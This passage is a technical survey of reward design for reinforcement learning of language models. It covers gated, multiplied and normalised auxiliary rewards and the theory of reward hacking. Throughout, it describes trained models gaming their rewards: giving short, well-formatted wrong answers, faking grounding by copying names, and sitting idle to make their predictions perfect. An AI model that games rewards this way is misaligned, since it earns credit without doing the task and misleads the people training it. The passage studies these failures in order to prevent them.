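The collapse can also happen with realistic rewards. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained another Qwen3-4B model on the equally weighted sum of correctness, format and length rewards. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. The model had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers.

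Liu and colleagues had tested the same kind of gate as TAG in January 2026. They gave DeepSeek-R1-7B one point for a correct answer and a second if that answer was also within 4,000 tokens, which is twice TAG's reward at λ = 1. Replacing an ungated length reward with this one under GRPO raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3%, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 2.1% to 29.2%. On the easier MATH benchmark, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.2%. The ungated sum had done much less damage here than in Li and colleagues' experiments, probably because 4,000 tokens are enough to solve most problems, so the gate had less damage to prevent.

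### Competition among correct answers

TAG ensures that a wrong answer never outranks a right one, but it can still discourage right answers. Under GRPO with the brevity reward, a long correct answer has a negative advantage when its reward, 1/(1 + λ), is below the group mean. This happens when

λ × (number of short correct answers) > number of wrong answers

At λ = 1, training therefore discourages long correct answers once short correct ones outnumber wrong ones. This happens late in training or on easy problems, where brevity is less likely to do harm. But it also happens on a problem that only some short solutions happen to get right.

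If every answer in a group is correct, the auxiliary reward alone determines the advantages, and λ makes no difference because only two reward levels remain. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) notes a similar cancellation when all the answers in a group agree. Under TAG, the size of the floor matters only in groups that contain wrong answers, long correct answers and short correct answers together. This may be why a sweep of λ from 0.25 to 4, which moves the floor from 0.8 to 0.2, had little effect. The 1.7B model's accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, with measurement noise of about 2 points either way.

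Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, found that this competition can substantially lower mathematics scores. They trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. They gated a length reward on the task reward and normalised each reward separately within the group before adding them. Removing all the gated rewards raised the average mathematics score by more than 7 points on every model, but lowered the writing score by more than 4.

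Separate normalisation makes the problem worse, because it enlarges tiny differences in the auxiliary reward even when the task reward varies. In a group of eight correct answers, one whose length score is 0.01 below the others gets a combined score of −2.47. Each wrong answer gets a smaller penalty, −1.87, in a group with four correct and four wrong answers where every correct answer has full marks for length.

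CONCUR-T, the method Leng and colleagues recommend, gives all answers with a perfect task reward the same auxiliary score. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the mathematics score rose from 41.3 to 48.8. A version that prevented only order reversals brought no such gain in mathematics, so most of the improvement came from giving correct answers equal auxiliary scores. The drawback is that shorter correct answers no longer earn more than longer ones, and the length scores of correct answers fell during training.

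### How TAG picks the task reward

TAG selects the main reward automatically. It trains a separate copy of the original model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then chooses the reward that moved the policy least, which Li and colleagues call the anchor. The copies are discarded, and the main run starts from the original model. Because the trial runs use smaller batches, each needs about 7.5% as many samples as the main run.

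Li and colleagues measure movement as the KL divergence of the trained policy from the original, divided by the average length of the answers. They estimate this by sampling answers from the trained policy and averaging how much more probable each token has become. A policy that has learned a bizarre shortcut produces it often, so these samples include text that the original model would almost never write. Sampling from the original model instead would miss this text. On Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, that reverse calculation gave 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have made brevity the anchor.

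With the chosen direction, the auxiliary rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far per token as correctness did, across all eight combinations of model and setting in the main experiments. But the measurement is noisy. On Qwen3-4B, the measured movement for correctness alone was 1.01 in one mathematics setting and 0.52 in the other, although the reward is the same in both.

Dividing by length also affects which reward the rule chooses. For Qwen3-4B, the brevity reward moved the policy by 4.18 per token and the correctness reward moved it by 1.01. If the brevity-trained copy writes nine tokens per answer and the correctness-trained copy writes 300, the totals per answer are about 38 and 303. Without the division, the rule would then choose brevity.

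The rule assumes that useful training changes a model less than exploiting a shortcut does. This may not hold for a task that requires a new format or an unfamiliar way of working. Even in these experiments, rewarding correctness moved Qwen3-4B 13 to 25 times as far per token in mathematics as in programming. The task reward may also have a shortcut, like the editable tests in VARL's countdown task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward that moves the model only a little may still not match the designer's aim.

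The rule fails most simply when a reward gives no training signal. If every completion already earns a reward, such as one for writing in English, training on it alone leaves the policy unchanged, so the rule selects it as the anchor. The gate is then always open, and TAG becomes a weighted sum of the remaining rewards, which brings back the shortcut. If no completion ever earns the reward, the rule selects it for the same reason, and every completion scores 0. A designer who knows which reward is the main one can avoid these failures by naming it as the anchor, since TAG's gate works the same way however the anchor is chosen.

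## Rewarding the use of sources: a smooth correctness gate and added rewards

TAG gives an auxiliary reward only to completions that succeed at the task. This suits brevity, because a short wrong answer is no better than a long one, but it suits the use of sources less well. Finding the right document is often a step towards the right answer, yet under a correctness gate, a model that finds the document and then misreads it gets no credit for finding it. An added reward gives that credit, but the model may then learn to look well sourced without getting more answers right.

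TEMPO mostly avoids this choice, because even a poor forecast usually earns some task reward for TEMPO's coverage gate to multiply. By contrast, an attempt at a question with a single right answer often earns no reward.

### A reward for looking well sourced

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The task reward is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: the answer's words that appear in the reference, and the reference's words that appear in the answer. Verma first added four other terms:

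R = F1 + aux

aux = w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions

The grounding term compares the answer's words with the retrieved passages. The other terms penalise the number of searches, near-duplicate searches and malformed tool calls. A wrong answer can score well on grounding because a name copied from an irrelevant passage counts as much as the right name.

At step 500, the agent got about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding to about 88%, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the run collapsed, with outputs so long that they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

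Verma concluded that the fault lay in the form of the reward, since the auxiliary terms paid out whether or not the answer was right. The replacement puts them behind a gate:

R = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × aux

Suppose the auxiliary terms add up to 0.4 for a well-grounded answer and 0 for a guess from memory. The two rewards are then:

| Answer | F1 | Gate | Sum | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, grounded | 1 | 0.731 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
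| Right, from memory | 1 | 0.731 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half right, grounded | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Half right, from memory | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, grounded | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Wrong, from memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the rewards are added, a grounded answer outscores a perfect answer from memory once its F1 exceeds 0.60. With the gate, its F1 must exceed 0.78. A less accurate answer can still outscore a more accurate one, but only if the two are similar in quality, and a completely wrong answer gets no reward for its grounding.

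A drawback is that the gate also covers the penalties. An agent that answers wrongly gets no extra penalty for making twenty searches or garbling its tool calls, while one that answers correctly is penalized for either. In a later chapter on web agents, Verma recommends leaving rewards and penalties for format, safety and repetition outside the gate, so that they apply even when the task fails.

### Does the gate need to be smooth?

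One of Verma's two reasons for preferring a smooth gate to a hard one is that it keeps the reward differentiable and the updates stable. But policy-gradient training never differentiates the reward, and F1 changes in steps anyway because it counts whole words.

The other reason, that a hard gate gives no signal to an answer that is almost right, is partly true. A hard gate would remove the extra reward for grounding in a near miss, but the near miss would still earn more than a failure because the first term of the reward is F1 itself, with no gate.

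As F1 goes from 0 to 1, the sigmoid rises only from 0.5 to 0.731, so the gate is roughly proportional to F1. Multiplying the auxiliary terms by F1 alone, with slightly smaller weights, would give almost the same reward.

The useful ingredient is therefore partial credit, and its value depends on how well F1 measures whether an answer is nearly right. F1 measures closeness in wording, so a wrong answer can receive a higher gate value than a correct one. In one of Verma's log entries, the answer correctly names Ouagadougou but in a full sentence, which lowers its F1 to 0.31 and its gate to 0.18. If the reference answer were "14 May 1999", the wrong answer "12 May 1999" would have an F1 of 0.67 and a gate of 0.44.

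*H²R* (2026) reports better results in mathematics with a hard gate than with a softer one, a counterexample to the idea that gates should be smooth. Its reward is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4) for a right one, where p is a score for the solution process. This is TAG's form with a floor of 0.6. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an accuracy of 45.65% with this hard gate, 41.30% with a softer gate that let wrong answers keep some process credit, and 39.13% with no gate. These percentages match 21, 19 and 18 problems out of 46, so the hard gate's lead over the softer one may be only two problems. The share of wrong answers with high process scores differed more clearly, at 0% with the hard gate, 18.7% with the softer one and 34.2% with no gate.

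Verma's gate is smooth but, like the hard gate in *H²R*, it gives no added reward to a completely wrong answer. The comparison is therefore better evidence against rewarding failures than against using smooth gates.

### What the gate improved

Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped after the gate was added. It is hard to say how much accuracy the gate added, because two evaluations of the best gated checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the conflict. These averages differ by more than the fall in accuracy that Verma attributes to reward hacking, and the ungated agent's 26.8% at step 500 lies between them.

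The ablations partly support the gate, but they complicate the explanation of the collapse. A later run with the ungated sum did worse than the gated version but did not collapse. A run that replaced the gate with a constant did worst. If the constant multiplied the auxiliary terms, that reward was also a weighted sum, so two sums with different weights gave different results. The weights may therefore matter more than Verma's explanation implies. Training on F1 alone led to excessive searching and then collapse, which suggests that the auxiliary terms were worth keeping in some form.

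Verma's agent scored slightly higher than Search-R1, a published 3-billion-parameter search agent, on TriviaQA (61.1% to 58.7%) but much lower on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things (18.5% to 43.5%). It averaged 28.2%, compared with 33.9% for Search-R1.

Verma also warns that the gate does not help a model that almost never succeeds. If F1 is close to zero on nearly every attempt, the gate stays closed and the model cannot learn from the auxiliary terms.

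### DAVID-GRPO: adding the share of required documents

In *Can David Beat Goliath?*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) worked with models in that position. They trained agents of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and later one of 7 billion, on questions that require facts from several documents. They limited each update to 144 attempts so that training would fit on four consumer graphics cards. Under these conditions, small agents tend to stop searching and answer from memory. An occasional lucky guess earns a reward, while a search that finds only some of the evidence usually ends in a wrong answer and earns nothing.

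Their method, DAVID-GRPO, adds a reward for retrieval:

R = 0.5 × answer reward + 0.5 × (required documents retrieved / required documents)

The table shows how this changes the advantages in a group of five, the size used in training. One attempt guesses the answer correctly from memory and the other four are wrong. The product is the answer reward times the share of required documents.

| Attempt | Answer reward | Share found | Answer alone | Product | Sum |
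|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no search | 1 | 0 | +2.00 | 0 | +1.12 |
| Wrong, all documents found | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | 0 | +1.12 |
| Wrong, half found | 0 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, no search (two) | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −1.12 |

Rewarding the answer alone discourages even the attempt that found everything. The product is zero for all five attempts, so the group has no effect on training. A reward like Verma's, which adds retrieval credit only to right answers, would give the same advantages as rewarding the answer alone, because the one right answer involved no search. Of these rewards, only the sum encourages the agent to look for documents.

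Groups with no right answer are common early in training. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, all five fail in 77% of groups. With the summed reward, the model can still learn from these groups as long as its attempts find different shares of the evidence. Han and colleagues found that all attempts failed to retrieve any required document in only 0.88% of groups.

DAVID-GRPO has two other parts. For the first 50 steps, every group includes one of four example solutions from a larger model. Later, when no attempt in a group earns the full reward, the agent goes back to the last useful search in the best attempt and tries to continue from there. Without the example solutions, the agent earned no reward at all, so an added reward does not help if the model never earns it.

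With all three parts, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered an average of 22.6% of questions exactly right across six benchmarks, compared with 11.9% for the best rival method on the same budget. It made 3.13 searches per question, compared with the rival's 0.45. The ablations used training questions with human-annotated evidence, and each began with training on the same example solutions. Further training on the answer alone reached 16.5%, adding the coverage reward raised this to 20.0%, and continuing from partial attempts raised it to 22.0%. Repeated runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the 3.5-point gain from the coverage reward is encouraging but could partly be luck.

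The choice of retrieval measure mattered at least as much. Training with a reward based on word similarity to the evidence reached only 13.6%, worse than training on the answer alone. When Han and colleagues changed their measure so that irrelevant documents lowered it, the full method's score fell from 22.0% to 14.8%. Searches on the HotpotQA benchmark dropped from 3.05 to 1.23 per question, because each further search risked lowering the reward.

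Han and colleagues did not test multiplying the rewards, so the case against it rests on the arithmetic. Adding them also has a drawback, since a wrong answer with all the evidence gets the same reward in the table as a right answer from memory. That is reasonable for teaching a model to search, but it is a poor final standard for a model that already knows how.

### GEAR: rewarding key evidence and penalising the rest

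Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, start from models that already have the sources in their prompt. Given a long document, models often copy large parts of it into their reasoning, and the attempts with the most copying tend to be wrong. The remedy, GEAR, rewards overlap with the passages needed for the answer and penalises overlap with everything else:

R = correctness + 0.1 × overlap with key evidence − 0.3 × overlap with distractors

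Overlap is the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also occur in the given text. Sequences that occur in both kinds of text do not count towards the penalty.

The small weights keep every right answer ranked above every wrong one without a gate, because a right answer earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1. TAG gives the same guarantee for rewards that are 0 or 1. Unlike TAG, GEAR still ranks wrong answers against each other.

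Fang and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models for about 100 steps on 3,200 problems with documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. These are the average scores on five benchmarks with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens:

| Training | 9B | 27B | 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 71.5 | 65.6 |
| Correctness alone | 70.2 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Correctness + key evidence | 61.9 | 72.9 | 71.2 |
| GEAR | 74.8 | 77.4 | 76.2 |

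Every model did better when trained with GEAR than with the correctness reward alone. When the reward for key evidence was added without the penalty, every model did worse than with correctness alone, and the 9B model lost most of the benefit of training. Adding only the penalty also hurt. On contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, the 9B model scored 78.5 with neither term, 72.0 with only the penalty and 81.3 with both.

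With only the evidence reward, the 35B model's reasoning on one benchmark grew from 2,808 tokens to 5,727, and a slightly larger share of it was copied text. Fang and colleagues attribute this to an incentive to copy from everywhere. That explanation doesn't quite fit the formula, which measures overlap as a share of the whole reasoning, so copying irrelevant text lowers it. But repeating key evidence raises the share, as does copying distractors that use the same short phrases. With both terms, the reasoning shrank to 2,066 tokens.

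The relative weights of the evidence reward and the penalty also mattered. With both set to 0.1, the 9B model scored 78.4, no better than with correctness alone. Raising the penalty weight to 0.5 and keeping the evidence reward at 0.1 gave 80.5. An added reward for source use can therefore work, but it may need a penalty to keep the model from exploiting it, and the ratio between the two weights may need tuning.

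### Small rewards at full strength

It is surprising that a bonus of at most 0.1 could lower a model's average score by 8 points. Fang and colleagues trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, and both methods divide by the standard deviation. This division may explain the drop, and *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) investigates that explanation in detail for GRPO.

In a group where every attempt fails, only the auxiliary rewards differ, so dividing by the group's standard deviation σ cancels their weight. If four failed attempts have auxiliary scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, whether the weight is 1 or 0.001. The weight matters only if it is so small that σ comes mostly from other differences between the attempts, or is smaller than the tiny constant that implementations add to it.

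Wang's experiments rewarded prediction instead of the use of sources. The agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and predicted what they would observe after each step. Success earned 10 points. The prediction reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy from one step to the next, so over an episode it could add at most 0.1 points, or 1% of the reward for success.

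This was enough to reduce the success rates of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to zero by training steps 30, 85 and 65, respectively, although the two larger models had improved at first. At the end, all three predicted their observations perfectly but ran every episode to the 50-step limit without completing a task. They had learned to stay where nothing unexpected happened. Wang's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't sit in a dark room.

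Lowering the weight did not help. With weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, the 4B model ended at a success rate of 1% or less each time, and the advantages stayed about the same size. The advantages reached 7 to 9, larger than in ordinary GRPO, because Wang's implementation compares every step of the four attempts, which gives up to 200 samples. When GRPO compares four whole completions, no advantage can exceed 1.73, but the weight cancels in the same way.

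The table gives the 4B model's success rate on 140 test games for a single run of each version:

| Reward | Division by σ | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task alone | Yes | 42.9% |
| Task + prediction | Yes | 0.7% |
| Task + prediction, groups with no success dropped | Yes | 40.7% |
| Task + prediction | No | 52.9% |
| Task alone | No | 57.9% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, as did dropping the groups in which every attempt failed. But in both cases, the model did at least as well without the prediction reward when the normalisation was the same. Removing the division after a collapse did not restore the agent.

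Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of equal variance. During training, this agent's success rate fell to 23.4%, about half the usual level, but not to zero. Full-strength noise does damage by itself, and the damage is worse when the policy can learn to control the score.

The same effect can occur with Verma's smooth gate. Suppose every answer in a group has an F1 of 0.1. The gate is then 0.052, and a difference of 0.4 in the auxiliary terms changes the reward by 0.02. After division by σ, the auxiliary terms still determine the whole ranking. A nearly closed gate therefore gives little protection when F1 is tied, and it protects fully only when F1 is exactly zero. A gate that stayed at zero below an F1 of 0.5, for example, would give all these answers the same reward, so the group would have no effect on the policy.

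### Which kinds of source use to gate

DAVID-GRPO also divides by σ, and in many of its groups every answer is wrong. In those groups, only coverage affects the advantages, and the division cancels its weight, so the advantages are full size whatever the weight is. This may be why changing the weight made only a modest difference, with average scores of 19.6%, 22.0% and 20.3% at weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

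The amplification that ruined Wang's agents therefore helps DAVID-GRPO. Wang's agents could improve their predictions by doing nothing, whereas an agent in DAVID-GRPO can raise its coverage only by retrieving a document that the question requires, which also makes a right answer more likely. Dropping the groups without a success would have protected Wang's agents, but in DAVID-GRPO it would discard the groups where coverage is most useful.

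An added reward is thus safest when a program can check for real progress towards the answer. That requires a list of the evidence each question needs, which most datasets lack. Han and colleagues built theirs by following links between Wikipedia articles and having a model write a question about each chain. Fang and colleagues took some of their evidence labels from synthetic tasks and got the rest by choosing passages and then generating questions from them. Without such a list, developers must rely on signs of source use, such as citation numbers or words shared with a retrieved passage. A policy can produce these without getting closer to the answer, so it makes more sense to gate rewards for them on correctness.

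The best form of reward may also change during training. While right answers are rare, most groups contain none, and a gate would waste most of the data. At a success rate of 50%, only 3% of groups of five have no right answer, so adding the rewards helps less, yet it still rewards wrong answers. For long tasks, Verma similarly recommends a soft gate early in training and a hard one once the model sometimes succeeds.

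Han and colleagues' results with a stronger model are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-7B, which could already search, reached 36.0% when it was trained on example solutions and then rewarded for the answer alone. Adding the coverage reward, which had helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model find evidence, lowered the score to 33.5%. The score rose to 37.7% only when the model was also trained to continue from partial attempts.

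## When a gate changes which policy is best, and the alternatives to multiplying

A reward for finding documents helped DAVID-GRPO's small agents but lowered the accuracy of its 7-billion-parameter agent. Except for one kind of added reward, any secondary reward carries this risk, whether the designer adds it or multiplies by it, because it can change which policy earns the most.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

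Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards along the way as guidance. A careless bonus can backfire. If an agent earns a point for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for stepping away, it does best by walking back and forth. The remedy is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to pay only for the change in potential:

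F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. Ng and colleagues prove that adding F never changes which policies are best, and that any other added reward changes them in at least one environment.

The guarantee holds because the intermediate potentials cancel when the shaping rewards are added up. With γ = 1, the sum over an episode is the last potential minus the first. For a language model, the first state is the prompt and each later state is the prompt plus the text so far. If the last potential is zero, the sum is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. Shaping can therefore give a model earlier feedback that a partial response looks promising, but it cannot favour one finished response over another.

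A gate exists to do exactly that. The gated reward can be written as

r × g = r + r(g − 1)

and the added term, r(g − 1), differs between responses to the same prompt. For a response with a task reward of 0.8 and a gate of 0.5, it is −0.4. The guarantee does not cover such a term, so the best policy may change.

Even with shaping, the guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how training proceeds. Wang's prediction reward was based on the change in accuracy from one step to the next, so most of it cancelled over an episode. The agents still collapsed, because GRPO's normalisation magnified the remainder.

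### Rewards that rank policies differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. With J for a policy's average reward, this means that there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never reverses the true order of two policies. But if the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms.

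That example works because the robot has only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can vary continuously, as a language model's probabilities can, an unhackable pair of rewards must either rank all policies in the same order or include a reward that is the same for every policy. For a finite set of policies, more useful unhackable pairs exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second result by adding the condition that the policies' average behaviours must not all lie on one line.

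Almost every gate fails this strict test. For a single prompt, two rewards rank all mixtures of responses identically only if one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. If some response has a task reward of 0, its gated reward is also 0, so the constant must be 0. The gate must then have the same value for every response with a positive task reward, which means it doesn't affect the ranking.

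A gated reward can be hackable even if the gate keeps responses in the same order. Suppose three responses have task rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the gate lowers the middle one to 0.2, which leaves the order unchanged. A policy that always gives the middle response has an average task reward of 0.5 and an average gated reward of 0.2, while a policy that gives the best response 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time averages 0.4 on both. Training on the gated reward therefore favours the second policy, which is worse at the task.

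Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition: a reward is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than a base policy. By this definition, a gated reward is hackable only if full training would leave the model worse at the task than it was before.

Both definitions also need a true reward to compare with, and the task reward is not always the right choice. In VARL's countdown experiment, the tests were faulty, and multiplying by the discriminator brought the reward closer to what the designers wanted.

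### A condition that protects the best responses

Suppose task rewards are never negative, no gate exceeds 1, and every prompt has at least one response that earns the highest possible task reward, r_max, with all gates at 1. Then every response that is best under the gated reward is also best at the task. This result takes only a few lines to derive, but none of the papers discussed so far states it.

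For any response,

r × g ≤ r ≤ r_max

and the response with all gates at 1 reaches r_max, so r_max is also the highest gated reward. Any other response that reaches it must have a task reward of at least r_max, which means exactly r_max. The gate then only breaks ties among the best answers.

If the condition fails, the same argument limits how much task reward is lost. Let g* be the highest combined gate value among the responses with the maximum task reward, r_max. The highest gated reward is at least r_max × g*, and a response's task reward is never below its gated reward. The response with the highest gated reward therefore has a task reward of at least r_max × g*. A combined floor of c ensures that g* is at least c, which gives the same limit as the 1/c bound on order reversals in TEMPO.

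A target set too high violates the condition. Suppose the best answer uses three sources, and each additional source distracts the model and lowers the task reward by 0.05. The evidence gate is the number of sources divided by the target, capped at 1.

| Sources | Task reward | Target 8 | Target 8, floor 0.8 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
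| 5 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With a target of eight, the answer with eight sources gets the highest gated reward, even though it loses a quarter of the task reward. A floor of 0.8 makes three sources the best choice again. But a policy that already uses eight would get less reward from using seven, six or five, and more only from using four or fewer, so training might never get it down to three. A target of three avoids this problem.

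If the extra sources did not lower accuracy, the condition would hold, because a padded answer could get full marks on both the task and the gate. The condition protects only what the task reward measures, so accuracy would not drop, but every answer would carry five useless sources.

The condition also fails if a factor never reaches its ceiling. No useful answer reaches 1 on GR³'s length factor, so with graded rewards a shorter, worse answer can earn more reward than a better one. A ceiling below 1 is harmless if a best answer reaches it. The proof also assumes that a gate depends only on the response. GR³'s factor, DARLING's diversity score and VARL's discriminator all change with the policy, so a good response can lose reward as it becomes more common.

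Finally, a perfect response may exist that the policy cannot produce reliably. Suppose a model can learn either to write freely, with a task reward of 0.7 and a gate of 0.5, or to fill in a template, with a task reward of 0.45 and a gate of 1. After multiplication, the template earns 0.45 and free writing 0.35, so training favours the template even if one response in a thousand would score perfectly on both the task and the gate. TAG's theorem describes a similar failure, in which a reliable shortcut beats honest attempts even though some responses earn both rewards.

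Designers can estimate g* before training by sampling many responses per prompt and looking at the gate values of the most accurate ones. Low values would suggest that the target is too high or that the model cannot yet meet it.

### Desirability functions and a soft "and"

Engineers were multiplying scores with minimum and target levels long before language models existed. *Multi-Objective Optimization and Hyperparameter Tuning With Desirability Functions* (2025) traces the approach to work by Harrington in 1965. Derringer and Suich published the widely used version in 1980, and NIST's *Multiple responses*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the formulas. For a property Y that should be high, with a lower limit L and a target T, the desirability is

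d = 0 if Y < L; ((Y − L) / (T − L))^s if L ≤ Y ≤ T; 1 if Y > T

The exponent s sets how quickly partial success earns credit. The overall score for k properties is the geometric mean:

D = (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_k)^(1/k)

TEMPO's evidence gate is the same function with L = 0, T = 8 and s = 1. The lower limit L is the level below which the whole product is unacceptable, however good its other properties are. It is not a floor on the score.

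NIST's example, from Derringer and Suich, is a tyre tread with three adjustable ingredients and four measured properties. The best recipe predicted from 20 test mixtures has desirabilities of 0.34, 1.0, 0.49 and 0.76, and an overall score of 0.60. NIST recommends testing the chosen recipe again because the fitted models predict some properties poorly. Unlike a citation count, which is easy to inflate, hardness is difficult to fake.

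Taking the k-th root can change which policy is best, because a policy's reward is averaged over many responses, though it does not change which single recipe is best. Suppose one policy's four factors multiply to 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another's always multiply to 0.3. The first policy has the higher average reward under the plain product, 0.5 to 0.3, but the second has the higher average under the geometric mean, 0.74 to 0.5.

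*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses a logarithm instead of a root. For two reward models with scores r₁ and r₂, and reference scores b₁ and b₂, the combined reward is

log sigmoid(r₁ − b₁) + log sigmoid(r₂ − b₂)

Each sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, and the sum of their logarithms is the logarithm of their product. This sum is high only if both scores are good, so it acts as a soft "and". It beat the baseline reward both when selecting the best of many sampled answers and in reinforcement learning that stayed close to the original model. The sum and the product rank samples identically, so the selection results support a product of sigmoids equally well.

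In training, raising one factor from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 0.41 to the sum of logarithms, whatever the other factor is. It adds only 0.25 times the other factor to a product, so the gain is small when the other factor is low. The sum of logarithms therefore keeps the incentive to improve an answer that is bad in another respect. It needs no floor, but the designer has to choose the reference scores instead.

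The drawback is that one very low reward can shrink the differences between the other answers' advantages in a GRPO group. With rewards of −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −10, the three good answers get advantages of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, so training hardly distinguishes them. A hard gate can't be used in this form, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

### Constraints with adjustable penalties

A designer who wants 95% of answers to cite a source could state that directly. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, let the designer set a limit on how often each kind of violation may occur. The cost of constraint k is 1 for a completion that violates it and 0 otherwise. The method normalises the task reward and each cost separately within the group, which gives Z_R and Z₁ to Z_K, and combines them:

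A = λ_R Z_R − λ₁Z₁ − … − λ_K Z_K

The weights add up to 1. During training, λ_k rises while violations exceed the limit and falls once they drop below it.

Girgis and colleagues tested this on simulated driving with a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. The benchmark score is itself a gated product, which multiplies a weighted average of qualities such as progress and comfort by four hard gates for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and the last three columns refer to real scenes.

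| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Progress | No collision | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.836 | 0.953 | 0.789 |
| GRPO on the product | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.944 | 0.897 | 0.800 |
| Constraints, normalised together | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.868 | 0.955 | 0.887 |
| Constraints, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.796 | 0.957 | 0.928 |

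Training on the product lowered the product on both kinds of scene. Training with constraints raised it on both when they were normalised separately, but only on real scenes when they were normalised together. Girgis and colleagues attribute the drop from training on the product to its hard gates, which remove the signal whenever a completion violates one. This is probably only part of the reason, because the model stayed on the road 79% of the time even before this training. In a group without violations, only progress and comfort differ, and GRPO gives those differences full weight. This would explain why progress rose while collisions increased. With separate normalisation, such a group counts only in proportion to λ_R, which can become small. The test scenes were also harder than the training scenes, so some of the loss may reflect poor generalisation.

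In a second experiment, on school mathematics problems, brevity was the main reward and correctness was a constraint, the reverse of their roles in the Lagrangian baseline that collapsed in the TAG experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 88.7% of problems correctly in 257 tokens on average. Liu and colleagues' GDPO, which has no constraints, reached 76.8% in 127 tokens.

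An acceptable violation rate is easier to interpret than a floor, but it is an average over prompts, so a 5% limit on uncited answers lets a model leave out citations on the hardest questions. If the model cannot meet a limit without failing the task, the penalty keeps growing until it outweighs the task reward.

### Normalising each reward separately

*MO-GRPO* has no adjustable penalties and adds the normalised rewards with equal weight:

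A = (R₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + (R_K − μ_K)/σ_K

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the ordinary GRPO advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. With this formula, both correlations are 0.71.

In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the model avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese at all. An evaluator model rated its output above the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% after training with MO-GRPO.

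Multiplying the rewards might not have prevented this. One published English answer scores 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, for a product of 0.56. The MO-GRPO model's Japanese answer scores 0.40 and 0.69, for a product of 0.28. The accuracy measure has an unintended floor, because an answer that isn't a translation still gets more than half marks.

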